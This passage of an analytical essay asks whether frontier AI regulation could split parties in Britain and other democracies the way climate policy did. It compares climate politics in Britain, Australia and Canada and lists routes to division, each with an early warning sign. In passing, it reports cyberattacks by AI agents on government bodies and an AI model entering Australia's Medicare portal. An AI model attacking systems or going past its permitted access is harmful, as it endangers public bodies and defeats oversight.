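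The environmental group Friends of the Earth drafted the original bill. Backbenchers from the three main parties introduced it in 2005, and 412 MPs eventually supported the campaign. The Labour government resisted until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, published his own draft in 2006. David Miliband, then environment secretary, said that Labour could not be the only major party against it. Competition between the parties pushed the government towards a stricter law.

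MPs then rarely voted on climate policy. They approved the net-zero emissions target in 2019 without a recorded vote, and the 2021 carbon budget went through a small committee without a full Commons debate, according to ECIU's *Analysis*.

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act. Her party was at 16% in a recent poll, behind Reform UK and Labour (Barber, *Kemi Badenoch called ‘Reform tribute act’*), and Reform had already promised to "ditch net-zero". The Conservative Party blamed the law for higher energy bills in *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), though an energy researcher told Carbon Brief that gas prices were the main cause. Theresa May, a former Conservative prime minister, called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*).

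Conservative MPs followed their leader. In February 2026, all 98 Conservatives and all eight Reform MPs who voted opposed a cut in companies' free emissions permits, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). In June, the Commons approved the next carbon budget by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The Conservatives and Reform voted against it. The gap between Labour and the Conservatives on climate votes had grown from about 4 points to nearly 100.

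### What broke the agreements

| | Australia | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cost | Electricity and gas bills | Petrol and heating | Energy bills, which the Act affected less than gas prices did |
| New leader | Abbott, December 2009 | Poilievre, September 2022 | Badenoch, November 2024 |
| Rival party on the right | Minor | Minor | Reform, leading the polls |
| Domestic industry | Mining companies won concessions, then welcomed repeal | Oil and gas matter to the economy, but the industrial charge outlasted the consumer one | Business leaders criticised the repeal pledge |

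In all three countries, a new conservative leader blamed climate policy for household costs. A hostile domestic industry was important in Australia but evidently not necessary in Britain. A strong rival on the right probably mattered much more in Britain, where the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform, than in the other two. Three countries are too few to establish which cause mattered most, and they are a biased sample because they were chosen because their agreements broke down.

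Party discipline made each change abrupt. Abbott won by a single vote, and a day later all but two of the Liberal senators who voted on the scheme opposed it. British parties agreed on climate policy for about 17 years, while frontier AI has been a political subject for about three, so a few years without a partisan split over AI are weak evidence that one won't develop.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

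Frontier safety rules would directly burden a handful of mostly American companies rather than households, so a British or Australian politician would find it hard to campaign against their cost as Tony Abbott did against the carbon tax. Stricter measures could change that, because voters would notice if a law delayed a model that millions of people wanted or that their employers relied on. Canada's carbon tax suggests that even a small cost can do political damage if people notice it every week.

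AI can also harm a government suddenly, and a company can be blamed for that harm in a way that none can be for a flood or a heatwave. Breese described reports of cyberattacks by AI agents from American laboratories on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Conservative parties usually present themselves as strong on national security, which gives them another reason to back controls on AI that could help terrorists.

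Badenoch said that Britain could not tackle climate change alone and that "being the goody-two-shoes of the world" would not persuade others. A British opponent of AI rules can make almost the same argument, since the most powerful models come from other countries.

British campaigners for AI rules are trying to repeat what Friends of the Earth did, but they have much less support so far. ControlAI had the backing of more than 100 members across both Houses in December 2025 and more than 125 by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The climate campaign had the backing of 412 MPs in the Commons alone. No leader of the official opposition has taken up the cause of AI rules as Cameron took up the climate campaign's.

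### Six routes and their warning signs

The next table is largely inference. It lists ways in which an American-style split could reach other democracies, with an observable sign for each.

| Route | Most exposed | Main obstacle | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from technology donors | Britain | Limits on foreign money and campaign spending | A party drops support for frontier rules soon after a large gift from an AI investor |
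| American trade and diplomatic pressure | European Union, Britain, Canada | Voters' dislike of foreign threats | A party promises to repeal AI rules in return for a trade deal |
| Disputes over speech and bias | Britain, Germany | Separate laws for online speech and frontier AI | A party leader calls model testing censorship |
| Sovereignty and growth | France, Germany | All main parties want a domestic industry | One party wants to exempt national developers and its rival objects |
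| Jobs, electricity and data centres | Ireland, Britain, the Netherlands | Local anger crosses party lines | A national party campaigns against data centres and for limits on AI |
| Populist parties copying American Republicans | Britain, Germany | Their own voters' fear of AI | A populist party votes as a bloc against a frontier AI bill |

### Technology money abroad

Technology donors could divide parties abroad by siding with one of them. The nearest British example came in late 2024, when Elon Musk discussed donating to Reform, but within weeks he turned against the party's leader, Nigel Farage. In 2025 Christopher Harborne, a British cryptocurrency investor who lives in Thailand, gave Reform £9 million, one of the largest donations in British political history.

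These cases are evidence that technology investors are interested in British parties. No public evidence suggests that either man was trying to buy a position on frontier AI. Harborne could give legally because he is British, and the government has since moved to tighten the rules on company and overseas money. German parties may accept no more than €1,000 from most donors outside the European Union. But Musk could still help the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) by endorsing it and interviewing its leader live on X before the 2025 election.

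Money can also reach policy institutes, which party donation rules do not cover. The foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has given or pledged more than £250 million to the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments and promotes AI in public services. Blair and the Reform MP Danny Kruger have both argued that AI will transform government, though they disagree about what it is for, according to The Register's *Tony Blair and the Reform party both want AI in government*. If technology money reaches both ends of British politics, it is more likely to make all parties reluctant to regulate than to set them against each other.

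### American pressure on other countries' rules

The Trump administration has openly used trade and diplomacy against foreign digital rules:

- **February 2025:** Trump threatened tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair.
- **June 2025:** Canada dropped its tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.
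- **August 2025:** Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept such taxes and rules.
- **December 2025:** American trade officials named Mistral among the European companies that could face retaliation for EU digital rules. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen those rules, from entering the country.

Most of these disputes concerned taxes, competition and online speech, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety. The British evidence is more direct, but it consists largely of campaigners' beliefs. Some argued in 2025 that American resistance was quietly shaping British AI policy, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). Ministers pointed instead to Britain's existing regulation.

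Britain's position became more awkward in September 2026. In the week that Trump called the danger a hoax, the British minister Louise Haigh was preparing to urge governments to listen to experts' warnings (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026)). A few days later, Andy Burnham announced a partnership with Trump to use AI to protect critical infrastructure. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) had predicted that Burnham would struggle to balance domestic priorities against a harsher international environment.

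So far, this pressure seems to have made governments cautious without dividing their parties. It could divide them if one party campaigned on closer ties with Washington and the other on resisting it. The Democrats' midterm victory may reduce that risk, since *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Lawfare, 2026) suggests the victory could bring closer American ties with Europe on AI.

### Imported quarrels over speech

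In September 2025 Farage told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Britain's online safety law threatened free speech, including that of Americans. Vice President Vance has made similar complaints about European governments.

These arguments concern social media, and no prominent British politician is known to have called frontier model tests censorship. The risk comes from how governments write their laws. If British ministers used their new power over AI safety to control what chatbots may say, Reform could attack "AI safety" in the same terms it already uses for online safety, and the suspicion might then spread to tests for dangerous abilities.

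Reform also has less reason than American Republicans to complain about chatbots. In research with over 280,000 data points, several AI systems mentioned Farage more than Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in answers about British politics (Sylhet Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders*). They gave the Conservatives less visibility than Labour or the Liberal Democrats. But a mention can be hostile, so these findings don't measure bias.

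The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans who want to work with Washington to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety instead of "AI safety". This wording could help them stay out of the American dispute.

### Sovereignty and growth

Worry about depending on American companies is spreading in Britain, and it can support either side of the argument over regulation. The government's science advisers warned in October 2026 that the country could end up as merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). One response is to spare British developers regulation so that they can grow, and another is to control the foreign systems that Britain already uses. Peers have asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI, and Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national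 security*, reported the view that Britain would also need to rely less on foreign technology.

Some Labour supporters want to combine AI sovereignty with AI safety. In *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, Coleman (2026) urged the party to adopt both as a single platform, but doubted that voters in Burnham's constituency were very worried about access to Anthropic's latest model.

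The argument about growth has already produced insulting labels. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and said there was too much doomerism at Westminster (PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026)). Such labels make it easier for politicians to divide into camps, but neither is tied to a party yet. Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, argued that embracing AI "is not about the left and the right" but about democrats against authoritarians, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*.

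British parties started from slightly different positions. Before the 2024 election, The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* described the Conservatives as offering innovators the most freedom, while Labour and the Liberal Democrats offered innovation with guardrails. This difference could widen if Britain acquired a frontier developer large enough to be worth defending.

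### Jobs, electricity and data centres

Data centres and unemployment could make the burdens of AI visible to voters, as carbon taxes did for climate policy. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a huge Meta data centre won the 2022 council election, and Meta halted the project soon afterwards. British ministers have approved data centres that local councils had refused, which gives opposition parties an easy local cause.

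Jobs may matter more in national politics. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, warned in September 2026 that rapid job losses could bring a "populist backlash" (IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026)).

None of this evidence concerns catastrophic risk. But voters who resent AI companies for other reasons may also support safety rules, and a party that campaigned against data centres would have little reason to defend the companies from those rules.

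### Populists as the stricter side

Reform has copied Trump in some respects. UnHerd (2025) reported that it planned to recruit ministers from outside politics, as he had, and The Register compared its calls for mass public-sector job cuts to Musk's. One might therefore expect Reform to oppose AI rules too.

Reform's voters may push the party in the opposite direction. *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, found that people who had left Labour since 2024 were markedly more worried about AI than those who stayed. Former Labour voters who no longer trusted the state to act tended to move to Reform, and those who still did moved to the Greens. This suggests that Reform would take a risk by speaking for AI companies. It does not establish that AI made anyone change party, because the same people may distrust many things.

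If British parties followed their voters' feelings about AI, age might also make the right the more hostile side, the reverse of the American pattern. More in Common found that older Britons are more suspicious of AI than younger ones, and both Reform and the Conservatives depend heavily on older voters. Labour voters use AI most, according to City AM. But NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, cites research in which political attitudes had only a small effect on preferences about regulating particular uses of AI, so voters' views do not yet commit either side to a position.

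Right-wing populists in government have been willing to regulate AI. In September 2025, Giorgia Meloni's coalition passed an Italian AI law that punishes harmful deepfakes and limits children's access to AI. The Senate approved it by 77 votes to 55, with most of the left-wing opposition voting against it. The law mainly covers uses of AI and adds little on frontier models, but the vote shows that parliamentary parties can divide over an AI bill with the populist right in favor.

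Like some American conservatives, a party could also be angry about AI without wanting a regulator. Reform might attack foreign technology companies and promise to protect British jobs, but still reject an inspectorate with the power to examine models. Its voters' fear of AI would then be less likely to lead to safety rules.

### A common dislike of American companies

Foreign companies are easy for politicians to oppose. When an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare portal, no Australian party had much reason to defend the company. Pressure from Washington can also unite a country. Canada's Liberals trailed the Conservatives by more than 20 points in the polls in January 2025 but won the election that April, after Trump had threatened the country with tariffs and annexation. Resembling Trump had become a liability for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, though he had other problems,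 including Trudeau's departure and the end of the carbon tax.

The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, tried to use this feeling in September 2026. He said Burnham's deal made Britain "more dependent on a Trump administration in the pocket of the tech bros", and proposed a treaty to pause superintelligence, enforced by an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes (Alencar (2026), in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*). Alencar called this the strongest criticism of AI from any leading British politician.

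Davey's approach could as easily divide parties as unite them. Conservatives and Reform supporters who fear AI may still want a close alliance with the United States, and might reject a treaty that its sponsors present as a stand against Trump. A British safety law could suffer as Biden's order did if its supporters made it a test of whether someone was for or against an American president.
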